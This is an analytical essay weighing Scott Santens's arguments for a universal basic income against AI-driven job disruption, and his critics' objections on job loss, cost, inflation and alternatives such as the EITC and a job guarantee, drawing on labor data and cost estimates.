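# Critics of Scott Santens's case for basic income in an age of automation, and his replies

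## What does Santens argue, and who disputes it?

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no work requirement or income test. Scott Santens, an American writer and campaigner, has argued since 2013 that automation makes UBI necessary, and he now argues the same about artificial intelligence. His critics include economists, columnists and bloggers. Some doubt that there will be much technological unemployment, which is lasting job loss that occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Others think UBI would cost too much or push up prices. Others prefer a different remedy, such as wage subsidies, a tax on automation, or a job guarantee, in which the government offers a paid job to anyone who wants one.

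Santens became interested in basic income through technology. He told Nick Wentz, in *AI, Automation, and the Urgent Case for Universal Basic Income*, that a conversation on Reddit led him to *Manna*, Marshall Brain's novella about two possible automated futures, and then to the history of basic income and its pilots. He has since argued for the policy and replied to its opponents on a blog, *UBI Guide*. His first book, *Let There Be Money*, grew out of *Why We Need Modern Monetary Theory (MMT)*, a long essay on the site Vocal. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he founded the Income To Support All Foundation, a non-profit that promotes basic income and funds projects that test it.

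In *The AI Pledge for Humanity* (2026), his latest project, Santens asks people with resources to commit part of their income or wealth to cash programs and UBI advocacy, and asks everyone else to sign. The founding signatories include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In his launch post, *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*, Santens complained that AI executives keep calling something like UBI necessary while very few of them spend anything on it. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) republished the post in April 2026.

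### The five claims

Santens argues that AI makes jobs and wages less reliable, and that because people depend on jobs for income, displacing workers also destroys consumer demand. He says giving everyone a basic income, which they could add to by earning, would protect both their incomes and consumer demand. He also argues that the country can afford it and that it is better than the alternatives.

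Santens's claim about jobs is milder than some of his critics suppose. In *A.I. Will Not Displace Everyone, Everywhere, All at Once* (2023), he asked readers to imagine a technical-support center with 100 employees. If AI cuts the average wait from 30 minutes to 3, customers are pleased, the firm wins business from slower rivals, and it may hire more people. If AI cuts the wait from 10 minutes to nothing, workers sit idle, and the firm might let 50 of them go unless it finds more customers. The technology is the same in both cases, but the effect on jobs depends on how much demand there is for what the workers can now produce.

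Santens argues that most people who lose a job to a machine find another, but usually a worse one. *The Real Story of Automation Beginning with One Simple Chart* opens with American oil rigs, which resumed drilling after the price of oil recovered, while most of the laid-off workers did not return. He argues that people pushed out of middle-skill jobs then compete for low-skill service work and bid down one another's pay. In an essay for a study of human resilience, Santens (2026) added that workers who keep their jobs lose too, since an employer who can credibly threaten to manage with fewer people has less reason to raise wages. Santens calls all this technological unemployment, which stretches the term, because a driller who ends up in a badly paid service job is not unemployed. Under this looser usage, a low unemployment rate is weaker evidence against him than it might seem.

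In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, Santens settles on 10 to 25 percent of jobs being disrupted, though it is hard to say how many people he expects this to affect. His sources include the World Economic Forum (22 percent of jobs disrupted by 2030), McKinsey (30 percent of American working hours open to automation by 2030) and an MIT project that found current AI technically able to do work worth 11.7 percent of US wages. These figures measure different things, and none is an estimate of how many people will be out of work. The McKinsey and MIT figures cover work that machines could do, whether or not it is ever automated.

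Santens also argues that because workers are customers, each layoff takes a little revenue from every other business. In 2023 he described a possible spiral in which the United States employs perhaps 120 million people instead of 165 million, and falling incomes and falling spending feed each other. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) formally modeled a similar loss of demand in *The AI Layoff Trap*, but concluded that a basic income would not change firms' incentive to automate. In his reply, *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Santens argued that the harm comes from requiring people to have a job to get an income. He welcomes automation and wants it to go as fast as it safely can.

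The spiral is not automatic, though, because the wages a firm saves become profits for its owners or lower prices for its customers, who can spend the money instead. Total demand falls only if the people who gain the money spend less of it than the people who lost it would have, and nothing else, such as lower interest rates, makes up the difference.

Santens proposes a basic income as a floor that no one's income can fall below. He gave Wentz the example of a person with a UBI of $15,000 a year and a job paying $25,000. That person has $40,000 before taxes and still has $15,000 after losing the job. The 2023 essay gives a longer example, in which a man named Jim loses his job because his employer no longer needs him. Without a basic income, Jim gets $1,500 a month in unemployment insurance for four months, then about $250 a month in food stamps for three more, then nothing. With a UBI of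 $1,200 a month, he has $2,700 a month for the first four months and never less than $1,200 after that, so he can hold out longer for a decent job, retrain or start a business. Once he is back at his old income of $70,000, he pays $7,000 more in tax to fund the program and so keeps $7,400 of his $14,400 a year in UBI.

Jim is an invented character, and Santens decides how his story ends, but the arithmetic shows that the floor rules out destitution. It gives less support to the claim about demand. Leaving aside unemployment insurance and existing taxes, Jim's income drops by $70,000 a year when he loses his job without a UBI. With one, it still drops by $63,000, because he was already receiving the payment while he worked. The floor raises what he can spend in bad times but replaces only a small part of his lost pay. For the claim about demand to hold, the payment must also raise spending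 across the economy or help people back into work.

Santens argues that a basic income would give people money to spend on things they want from other people, as diners in New Orleans seek out a brunch with a live jazz band even though recorded music would cost less. He also argues that workers who could afford to refuse a bad offer could bargain for a better one.

Santens gives two answers to the question of whether the country can afford a basic income. First, he argues that critics quote the gross cost (the payment multiplied by the number of recipients) when they should use the net cost, which subtracts what people pay back in taxes to fund their own payment. He puts the net cost of a poverty-line basic income at about 2 percent of GDP. His second answer draws on Modern Monetary Theory (MMT), the view that a government issuing its own currency is limited by real resources and inflation,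 not by revenue. In the essay behind his book, Santens compares the economy to a bathtub. Government spending runs in from the tap, taxes run out through the drain, and inflation is the overflow. The tub can also grow, since businesses expand when they have more customers than they can serve. On this view, a basic income is limited by what the economy can produce, and Santens told Wentz that inflation was the strongest objection to his proposal.

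In *Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend*, Santens objected that a guaranteed job, one alternative to basic income, helps the person who takes it but not a parent at home, a retired person or a worker whose pay has stagnated for decades. Among the other alternatives, unemployment insurance misses most of the unemployed, and the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US tax credit that adds to the income of low earners, pays nothing to people without earnings. But his reply to Porter lists public employment among the policies that could supplement a basic income, so he mainly disagrees with those who want a job guarantee instead of a basic income.

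### The dividend

Santens's second justification is that the payment is a return on something everyone already owns. The US military research agency DARPA has funded AI research since the 1960s, and the National Science Foundation paid for the work behind Google's PageRank algorithm. Companies then trained their models on text, images and music made by billions of people. Nobody can work out how much each person's words contributed to a given answer, so Santens concludes that everyone should get an equal share. He builds on an older argument from the political economist Gar Alperovitz that most of what an economy produces today rests on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, which no living person earned.

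The case for basic income as a dividend would hold even if every worker kept their job. Santens makes this point himself, and *The AI Pledge for Humanity* states that UBI "need not wait for AI to justify it". A critic who proved that AI creates as many jobs as it destroys would therefore weaken the case for basic income as insurance, but not the case for it as a dividend.

Santens's argument for a dividend does not, however, justify the amount he proposes. He takes his benchmark from a 2025 study by Carter Price of the RAND Corporation, who estimated that the bottom 90 percent of American workers would have earned $3.9 trillion more in 2023 if income growth had stayed as evenly spread as it was in 1975. Santens assumes that the figure has grown since, divides it among all adults and arrives at about $1,390 a month, close to the $1,400 per adult and $500 per child that he proposes. But Price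 measured a change in the distribution of income, not the value of public research or training data, and Santens blames that change on weaker unions, a lower minimum wage, tax cuts and deregulation.

The form of the payment is also open to dispute. Santens remarks that nobody offers stockholders food or housing instead of cash. But stockholders have a legal claim on a company's profits, while the people whose writing trained a language model so far have mostly a moral one. A reader could accept the moral claim and still want the money to go to schools or hospitals.

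### The critics

SocraticGadfly (2020) is one of two critics who write about Santens by name. *Once more, Scott Santens is deconstructed* is a hostile blog post that attacks his claims about jobs, cost and alternatives. The blogger thinks that Santens overstates the threat from robots, noting that self-driving trucks then ran only on empty stretches of rural interstate, and would rather repair existing programs and expand the EITC. Much of the post is about Santens's motives, which have no bearing on whether his claims are true. One piece of its arithmetic is correct. Santens had said that $1,000 a month per adult and $300 per child would eradicate child poverty, but a single parent with one child and no other income would have received $15,600 a year, less than the 2020 federal poverty guideline of $17,240 for two people. His 2026 amounts would give the same household $22,800, which is above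 the current guideline.

The libertarian magazine Reason published a more searching critique, *Universal Basic Income Proposal Still Fails to Pass Libertarian Scrutiny*. The writer mainly disputes the claim about demand, arguing that if the government moves money from one person to another, the second can buy more only because the first can buy less. Richer people do save more of their income, the writer grants, but their savings fund the investment that makes goods cheaper for everyone. Santens has the stronger argument when factories and workers are idle for lack of customers, because extra saving may not turn into investment then, but the objection is strong when the economy is near full capacity. The writer also regards funding a UBI with new money as a hidden tax through inflation, wants to strengthen workers by abolishing occupational licensing and zoning rules, and rejects the idea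 that everyone has an equal birthright to land, on which part of the dividend argument rests.

Santens has answered other critics by name. Eduardo Porter, a journalist who criticized UBI in the *New York Times* in 2016 and in the *Guardian* in 2025, disputes its affordability and prefers wage subsidies. The publisher Steve Forbes opposed UBI in a video and an article in August 2020, objecting to giving people a paycheck whether they work or not, and Santens published a response. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas disagree with Santens more narrowly. They share his worry about lost demand but differ on the remedy, favoring a tax on automation.

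Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at Bard College and a leading advocate of the job guarantee, disputes the claim that UBI beats the alternatives. In Real Progressives' *Basic Income Guarantee vs Federal Jobs Guarantee* (2016), she objects that cash for all gives people access to the economy as it stands without adding the care, housing or decent jobs that it lacks. The *New Economy Journal* has presented her and Santens as champions of rival policies, but no published exchange between them has come to light.

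The other is David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, whose work bears on the claim that jobs are becoming less reliable. Autor has argued that commentators exaggerate how much machines replace workers and overlook how much they make workers more useful. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. Santens has used Autor's research as evidence for his own side, and his chart showing the disappearance of middle-skill work carries Autor's name.

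## Do low unemployment and past job creation refute him?

Most economists do not expect machines to cause lasting mass unemployment. They start from the fact that a job consists of several tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays but also consults with patients and manages staff. A machine usually takes over some of the tasks and leaves the rest to people. Those remaining tasks can become more valuable, because a worker who no longer does the routine ones gets more of the others done. And when customers or owners spend what automation saves, they create work elsewhere, some of it in new occupations.

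Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *US Labor Market Experiencing Unprecedented Calm* (2017) that technology creates jobs for everyone from cashiers to doctors because people spend the money it saves. He expected this to continue because consumers want far more than they have. Santens objects that people cannot spend money they do not have. ITIF also criticized an Oxford estimate that computers could take over 47 percent of American jobs, pointing out that the supposedly vulnerable occupations included fashion models, barbers and school bus drivers. Santens opened a 2015 essay with that estimate, though he now uses much lower figures.

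### What Autor found

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller studied new work by matching job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index of occupations since 1940 with census records and patents. They found that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognize web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. Someone who asked in 1940 which existing occupations machines would take would have missed more than half of the jobs that people held in 2018.

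This is good evidence that the amount of work is not fixed. It is weaker evidence about what happens to people in the meantime, because it covers 78 years and does not follow individual workers. Autor and Thompson concede that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers. They also note that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising during the Industrial Revolution, longer than most careers.

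*New Frontiers* also uses patents to distinguish inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from inventions that make its workers more useful. Automation reduced demand for workers, and this effect has grown stronger over the past four decades. Inventions that help workers raised demand, but that effect has not grown as much. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most of it has been in high-paid professions, with a smaller part in low-paid services.

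Autor and Thompson then studied how automation affects pay. They followed 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and used the specialized vocabulary in descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate how much expertise it required. Accounting clerks lost the easy part of their work to automation, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the difficult part, tracking and pricing, and kept counting and stocking. More people could now do the job, so employment grew by 175 percent and wages fell by 13 percent.

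The example of inventory clerks weakens the argument that job growth refutes Santens. Their occupation nearly tripled in size because technology had made it easier to enter and worse paid, which is close to what he says happens to displaced workers. But automation made the accounting clerks who kept their jobs better off, which counts against his view.

Autor is more worried than Santens about the distant future. He subtitled his 2022 paper *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* "From Unbridled Enthusiasm to Qualified Optimism to ...". He and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They take seriously a future in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people. Workers now receive roughly 60 percent of the value that rich economies produce, but in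 that future most people would have nothing left to sell. Santens has written that "there is no future where there are zero jobs", because people will always pay other people for things like live music.

### Worse jobs

In *Everything You Think You Know About The History and Future of Jobs* (2015), Santens reproduced a chart from a paper Autor had just published and remarked that the two of them "reach different conclusions". Autor does not seem to have replied. The chart ranks occupations by skill and plots the change in each one's share of employment over successive periods from 1979 to 2012. Low-skill work grew faster in each period, middle-skill work shrank, and growth in high-skill work faded after 1999. Santens concluded that new jobs are mostly low-skill and badly paid. He asked whether someone who once earned $40,000 in manufacturing is better off carrying glasses in a bar for $20,000.

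The question is fair, but Santens overstates what the chart shows. He writes that low-skill jobs have been replacing both middle-skill and high-skill ones since the 1970s. The passage he quotes from Autor describes a U shape in the earlier decades, with gains for both low-skill and high-skill jobs, and a stall in high-skill jobs only between 1999 and 2007. The chart also tracks occupations rather than individual workers, so it cannot show that the people who left factories are the ones now working in bars. Autor and Thompson offer Santens better support when they remark that workers who change occupations after losing a job suffer substantial and lasting pay cuts.

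Santens also cites a study of industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared American local labor markets between 1993 and 2007. He reports that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.5 percent, and that no occupation or education group made offsetting gains. This is evidence against the claim that lost work always comes back. But a comparison between places cannot detect jobs that cheaper goods create across the whole country, so the study is better evidence of local losses than of the national effect.

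Other economists accept that pay has been weak but deny that machines are to blame. Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame the power of employers, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement. They argue that wages mostly follow technology when employers have little power, but that laws, unions and social norms can change wages a great deal when employers have a lot. Santens partly agrees, since he also blames weaker unions for much of the rise in inequality. If Bivens and Zipperer are right, he can still argue that a basic income would help workers bargain, but he cannot use four decades of disappointing wages as evidence of what automation does.

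### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for one and have looked for one in the past four weeks. To show what this misses, Santens gives the example of a person who had a secure 40-hour job with benefits and now works 80 hours a week at three insecure jobs for less money. The unemployment rate does not rise in this case because the person still has a job, and it also does not rise when someone gives up looking for work.

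The latest figures support him on this point. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau put unemployment in November 2026 at 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, even though 123,000 fewer people had jobs. The number of unemployed fell by about 900,000 because the labor force, everyone working or looking for work, shrank by a million. If those million people had still been looking, the rate would have been about 4.6 percent. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month. Economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

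Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that analysts drew opposite conclusions. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers could not add many jobs because almost everyone who wanted one already had one. Autor (2024) had predicted roughly this. He observed that everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive, and that without a big change in immigration policy, rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs.

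Pay does not fit that account very well. Hourly wages rose by 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly less. Employers who are short of workers normally have to offer larger raises. But the shrinking labor force is poor evidence that AI is displacing workers. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent over the year, but it has barely moved since January, while AI kept spreading all year. In his 2015 essay, Santens treated a share of 62.6 percent as a sign that work was disappearing. In November 2025 the share was almost the same, although the population had aged.

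The 4.0 percent unemployment rate doesn't count everyone who wants more work. In November, another 5.5 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job, and 4.5 million part-time workers wanted full-time hours. Adding both groups to the unemployed brings the total to nearly 10 percent of everyone who works or wants to. However, both groups shrank that month.

The unemployment rate also does not capture an older decline in work among men. The blog post *Technological Unemployment* (2018), on Slate Star Codex, reported that the share of men of prime working age in the labor force fell from about 97 percent in the 1950s to about 88 percent. Low unemployment can evidently coexist with such a decline, but this one began decades before modern AI, and the trend alone does not show how much of it machines caused.

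### The missing white-collar jobs

The most interesting recent evidence for Santens is a slowdown in white-collar hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, backed by two dozen companies and philanthropies (The Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). According to the report, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its pre-pandemic trend, because of slower hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

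Santens foresaw some of this in his 2023 essay, where he expected the new AI models to hit the upper-middle of the labor market harder than earlier automation had and noted that a firm might shrink by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau's November figures fit a market with few layoffs, since the number of people jobless for less than five weeks was 623,000 lower than a year before.

Still, 1.5 million is less than 1 percent of American employment, and it is a distance from a trend line, not a count of people out of work. A different starting date would change it. Companies also hired heavily for office jobs in 2021 and 2022 and then faced much higher interest rates, so some slowdown would have come without AI. The report names AI only as a possible cause. Among college graduates aged 25 and over, unemployment fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent during the year.

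Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported new data showing that generative AI has made finding work as hard as in a major recession for some new graduates, especially in computer science. This is also a problem for Autor and Thompson, who predicted that AI coding tools would lower the pay of junior programmers but might increase their numbers, as people with weaker technical skills entered the field. So far, it seems to be getting harder for beginners to enter. Economists who point to the national unemployment rate are right that there is no general jobs crisis, but the rate is a poor guide to the market for entry-level professional jobs.

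### How much is 10 to 25 percent?

Porter argues that ordinary taxes cannot pay for UBI if AI wipes out most work, and that nobody needs UBI if it doesn't. Santens replies that the outcome will probably fall between the two, with 10 to 25 percent of jobs disrupted, a range he supports with five estimates.

| Source | Figure that Santens cites | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum (2025) | 22% of jobs by 2030 | Jobs created plus jobs lost, worldwide |
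| Gerald Huff Fund for Humanity and National Science Foundation (2025) | 25% of jobs by 2028 | Jobs that AI could disrupt |
| McKinsey (2023) | 30% of US working hours by 2030 | Hours that machines could take over |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 25–50% of the work in two-thirds of jobs by 2033 | Work that AI could take over, or 17–33% of the total |
| MIT's Iceberg Index | 11.7% of US wages | Overlap between paid work and what AI can already do |

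The World Economic Forum's figure supports his case least. Its 22 percent is the sum of new jobs equal to 14 percent of current employment and lost jobs equal to 8 percent, a net gain of about 78 million jobs between 2025 and 2030.

McKinsey has since published an estimate that comes closer to counting people. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to move to new ones. The range is about 4 to 10 percent of today's workers, so its high end just reaches the bottom of Santens's range.

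Their report also reverses his picture of good jobs giving way to bad ones. They expect more than 70 percent of the declining employment to be in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, and about 60 percent of the growing employment to be in the top two-fifths. But many workers would have trouble moving from one to the other, because about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining. Santens wants a basic income to support people through a long, badly paid search for their next job, which can happen even while the number of jobs is rising.

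His range answers Porter's dilemma because it describes a future that Porter leaves out, but it is too vague to test as a forecast. "Disruption" could mean that a job disappears, that its holder has to retrain or that some of its tasks change. Ramírez and colleagues think more than 70 percent of workers will have to adapt to new tasks to some degree. Even in an ordinary month, American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people. Low unemployment can't count for or against Santens until he specifies which group he means, how much income it will lose and for how long.

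### Two forecasts that can be checked

In his essay about oil rigs, Santens predicted that the next recession would put more than ten million people out of work and cut the share of 25-to-54-year-olds with jobs from 79 percent to 69 percent or lower. He expected employers to then discover that they had not needed those workers. The share fell almost that far in April 2020, to just under 70 percent, though the cause was a pandemic. But employers hired people back, contrary to his prediction, and by 2023 the share was above 80 percent, higher than when he wrote.

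His warning about truck drivers was more specific. In *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, which BIEN summarized when it came out in May 2015, Santens called the replacement of truckers inevitable and expected the disruption to start between 2020 and 2030. He thought the only real barrier was legal. He foresaw "over 3 million unemployed truckers" in the near future, along with millions of people who work in the motels and restaurants that serve them.

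His starting figure was high for the long-distance trucks he had in mind. He took 3.5 million drivers from a trade association, while the government's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015* counted 1,678,280 heavy-truck drivers, excluding the self-employed. By May 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,044,400, or 22 percent more, though a small part of the rise comes from a new definition that includes tow-truck drivers. The Bureau put their median pay at $40,260 in 2015 and $60,320 in 2025, a bigger increase than in consumer prices. In *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, it projects that jobs will grow another 4 percent by 2034.

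Employment at trucking companies, which includes office staff and mechanics, has fallen slightly of late. FreightWaves' *Job growth in truck transportation remains muted* reported that it dropped from 1,493,100 to 1,467,200 during 2025, a loss of less than 2 percent, and had barely changed by June 2026.

Santens's prediction runs until 2030, and the self-driving trucks he described now exist. In 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver. But Texas had allowed driverless vehicles on its roads since 2017, so state law was not the reason trucks there still had human drivers for the next eight years.

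## Is a basic income too costly, wasteful or inflationary?

Eduardo Porter wrote in *Why a Universal Basic Income Will Not Solve Poverty* (New York Times, 2016) that UBI's "first hurdle is arithmetic". He cited Robert Greenstein of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, who estimated that giving $10,000 a year to each of 300 million Americans would cost more than $3 trillion, nearly all the federal government's tax revenue at the time. Porter also thought much of the money would go to people who did not need it, because "a universal income divorces assistance from need". Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told him that paying even $5,000 to the 250 million Americans who were not poor would cost about $1.3 trillion a year. Porter suggested expanding the EITC or subsidizing jobs such as repairing schools and filling potholes.

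Nine years later, Porter (2025) gave a much higher cost in *Why Universal Basic Income Still Can't Meet the Challenges of an AI Economy*. He imagined paying every adult $53,000, the median earnings of American workers. That would cost over $14 trillion, or about 45 percent of GDP, while American governments at all levels have collected less than 30 percent of GDP every year since the 1960s. He argued that the country's current problem is service jobs that don't pay a living wage, and that UBI is "an extraordinarily expensive tool to fix that".

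Santens answered that UBI advocates do not propose paying everyone a median wage. His own proposal of $1,400 a month per adult, or $16,800 a year, is less than a third of Porter's $53,000. But Porter chose that figure because he was imagining an economy in which AI had ended paid work, and there $16,800 a year would be a steep drop in income for most people. Porter also noted that Andrew Yang's $1,000 a month per adult would leave a couple with two children 25 percent below the poverty line. Santens's plan would give that family $45,600 a year, well above the line, but would cost about $4.9 trillion nationally before taxes.

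### Gross and net cost

In 2017 Santens put the cost of a smaller UBI, $12,000 per adult and about $4,000 per child, at $900 billion. The blogger SocraticGadfly replied that it would cost $4 trillion, more than the entire federal budget of $3.85 trillion. SocraticGadfly, who admitted not reading Santens's whole article, had counted every child as an adult, which added about $600 billion. Without that error, the gross cost is still about $3.3 trillion, so most of the gap comes from different definitions of cost.

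The World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) explains the $900 billion figure. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 in new tax adds no net cost, so the calculation counts only people who end up with more money than before. It assumes a flat 40 percent income tax.

Santens now relies on an estimate by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach for a UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child, slightly above the poverty line. They assume a 50 percent phaseout rate, meaning a special tax takes back 50 cents of each dollar of other income until a household has repaid its whole UBI. An adult who lives alone and earns $20,000 gets $16,000 and pays back $10,000, for a net gain of $6,000. At $32,000 in earnings, the adult breaks even and the special tax stops.

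The gross cost of this plan is $4.86 trillion. Santens puts its net cost at $605.5 to $649.2 billion, or 2.07 to 2.29 percent of GDP, figures he took from a working paper. Widerquist and Rossbach have since published a higher net estimate of $783.7 billion, or 2.67 percent of GDP.

The $605.5 billion figure comes from a rough method that treats everyone in an income bracket as one household. A single adult earning $40,000 pays $20,000 and receives a UBI of $16,000, and the method wrongly subtracts the $4,000 difference from the total. It also leaves out larger families with incomes over $70,000 who still gain. For example, a couple with two children and an income of $90,000 would be $3,000 better off. Widerquist and Rossbach corrected both errors by calculating the result for each household in a census survey.

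Santens stresses that a poverty-line UBI has become more affordable over time. Its net cost fell from 7.98 percent of GDP in 1970 to 2.67 percent in 2024, according to published figures. But this is largely because the official poverty line rises with prices and not with the size of the economy. Santens also wants the payment to grow with productivity, in which case it would not keep shrinking as a share of GDP.

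### The taxes behind the net cost

Even with a low net cost, a basic income could require a large tax increase. To pay out $4.86 trillion without borrowing or cutting other programs, the government would have to collect another $4.86 trillion in taxes, compared with total federal spending of $6.75 trillion in 2024. About two-thirds of Americans would pay at least as much in new taxes as they received. Weidinger (2024), in *Small-Dollar Demonstration Projects*, adds that recent proposals generally supplement existing welfare programs, so they free up little money.

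A reader commenting on *UBI isn't designed for technological unemployment*, a post on an online forum, gave a good example of why the gross sum can still mislead. Suppose the United States paid everyone $1 million and charged everyone a flat tax of $1 million. The program's gross cost would be $300 trillion, but its only real cost would be administering it, since nobody would end up richer or poorer or have any new reason to work more or less. Actual taxes, though, rise with income, so they affect how much people gain by working. The Tax Policy Center's *A Universal Basic Income?* likewise notes that withdrawing benefits as income rises is in effect a higher tax rate.

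For low earners that rate could be very high. In Widerquist and Rossbach's example, a couple with two children breaks even at $96,000. Below that level they pay the 50 percent special tax on top of payroll tax and, once they earn enough, income tax. They lose almost 70 cents of each extra dollar as they approach $96,000, and about 20 cents beyond it. Widerquist and Rossbach reply that such families still come out ahead, because their UBI exceeds the special tax they pay. That is true, but a parent deciding whether to work more hours would keep only about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Lowering the rate would raise the net cost, and Widerquist and Rossbach have not estimated by how much.

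They also count existing benefits as income. A retired person with $20,000 in Social Security would get the $16,000 UBI and pay back $10,000, for a net gain of $6,000. But many retirees would object to a 50 percent tax on their Social Security, and exempting it would add to the cost.

Econlib's *The hardest problem in public policy* puts the cost of ending poverty lower, at about $240 billion a year, most of which could come from raising the top tax rate from 37 to 50 percent. But that sum covers only the difference between poor people's incomes and the poverty line. To spend no more than that, the government would have to withdraw a dollar of aid for every dollar a poor person earned. The Widerquist and Rossbach plan costs more in large part because it withdraws aid at a lower rate, so people keep more of what they earn.

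Santens has not always distinguished revenue from net cost. In HuffPost's *Universal Basic Income Is the Best Tool to Fight Poverty*, his 2016 reply to Porter, he said that a UBI of $12,000 per adult and $4,000 per child would need about $1.5 trillion in additional revenue. A year later he gave a figure of $900 billion for the same payments. Both figures could be right, because the government must collect money from many people who get it straight back. But he told Wentz that $1.5 trillion was the net cost.

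Santens has been more specific about taxes in recent posts. He estimates that a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT), a tax on what people buy, would raise $1.76 trillion a year. He would also make corporations with more than $100 million in revenue issue new stock worth 1.5 percent of their shares each year, raising over $1.4 trillion. Together these would cover almost two-thirds of his plan's gross cost. They would also equal more than a tenth of GDP, a much bigger political demand than his figure of 2 percent suggests.

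### Universal checks or targeted aid?

A negative income tax can leave everyone with exactly the same income as a UBI, even though it seems to avoid wasting money on the rich by paying the most to people with no income and less as income rises. The table compares the two for a single adult, with the same $16,000 payment and 50 percent rate, and leaves out all other taxes.

| Earnings | UBI | New tax | Final income with UBI | Negative income tax payment | Final income with negative income tax |
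|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| $10,000 | $16,000 | $5,000 | $21,000 | $11,000 | $21,000 |
| $20,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $26,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $32,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 | $0 | $32,000 |

In *Negative Income Tax is Not Cheaper Than Universal Basic Income*, Santens quotes Milton Friedman, the free-market economist who popularized the negative income tax, as saying in 2000 that a basic income is "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax" if taxes start with the first dollar earned. This equivalence largely answers Porter's complaint about waste, because a surgeon who gets a $16,000 check and pays at least that much in new tax gains nothing. Summers's $1.3 trillion figure includes the checks but not the taxes.

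Santens goes further and argues that UBI is more progressive than a negative income tax, because its taxes can fall on the rich instead of on people in the phaseout range. He illustrates this with a Monopoly game in which five players have incomes from $0 to $1,000. His figures imply that switching from a negative income tax to a UBI takes $2.50 from the richest player, gives it to the second-poorest, and leaves everyone else the same. That difference comes from the graduated tax rates he pairs with the UBI, and a government could pair similar rates with a negative income tax.

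His argument about administration is better. To pay a negative income tax, officials need to know each person's current income. If they use last year's tax return, someone who loses a job in March could wait a long time for the right amount. A UBI is paid whatever the person's income, and the tax office makes adjustments later. According to Santens, the EITC, which pays once a year, misses about one in five eligible people, and about one in four of its payments is wrong. He also cites a University of Essex experiment in which people did a paid task. Those who paid the tax on their work out of a benefit they had already received were about three times as likely to quit early as those who paid it out of their earnings. He grants that this needs more research.

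Other programs miss far more people. In his 2016 reply on HuffPost, Santens reported that in Wyoming only 1 in 100 people below the poverty line received TANF, the main cash welfare program for poor families, and that 76 percent of people eligible for housing aid did not get it. He blames bureaucracy, but the long waiting lists he describes for housing aid also suggest a shortage of money, which Congress could fix without a UBI. Landlords also turn away people with housing vouchers. Chicago forbids this, yet a real-estate broker there said that perhaps one in ten landlords would accept vouchers. Cash would help with that, and it spares people the stigma of proving that they are poor.

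Porter's EITC would do little for people who lost their jobs to AI. For people in badly paid jobs, which Porter considers the more urgent problem, it has an advantage over a UBI because it grows with a worker's first earnings and so rewards taking a job. The net gain from a UBI starts shrinking with the first dollar earned.

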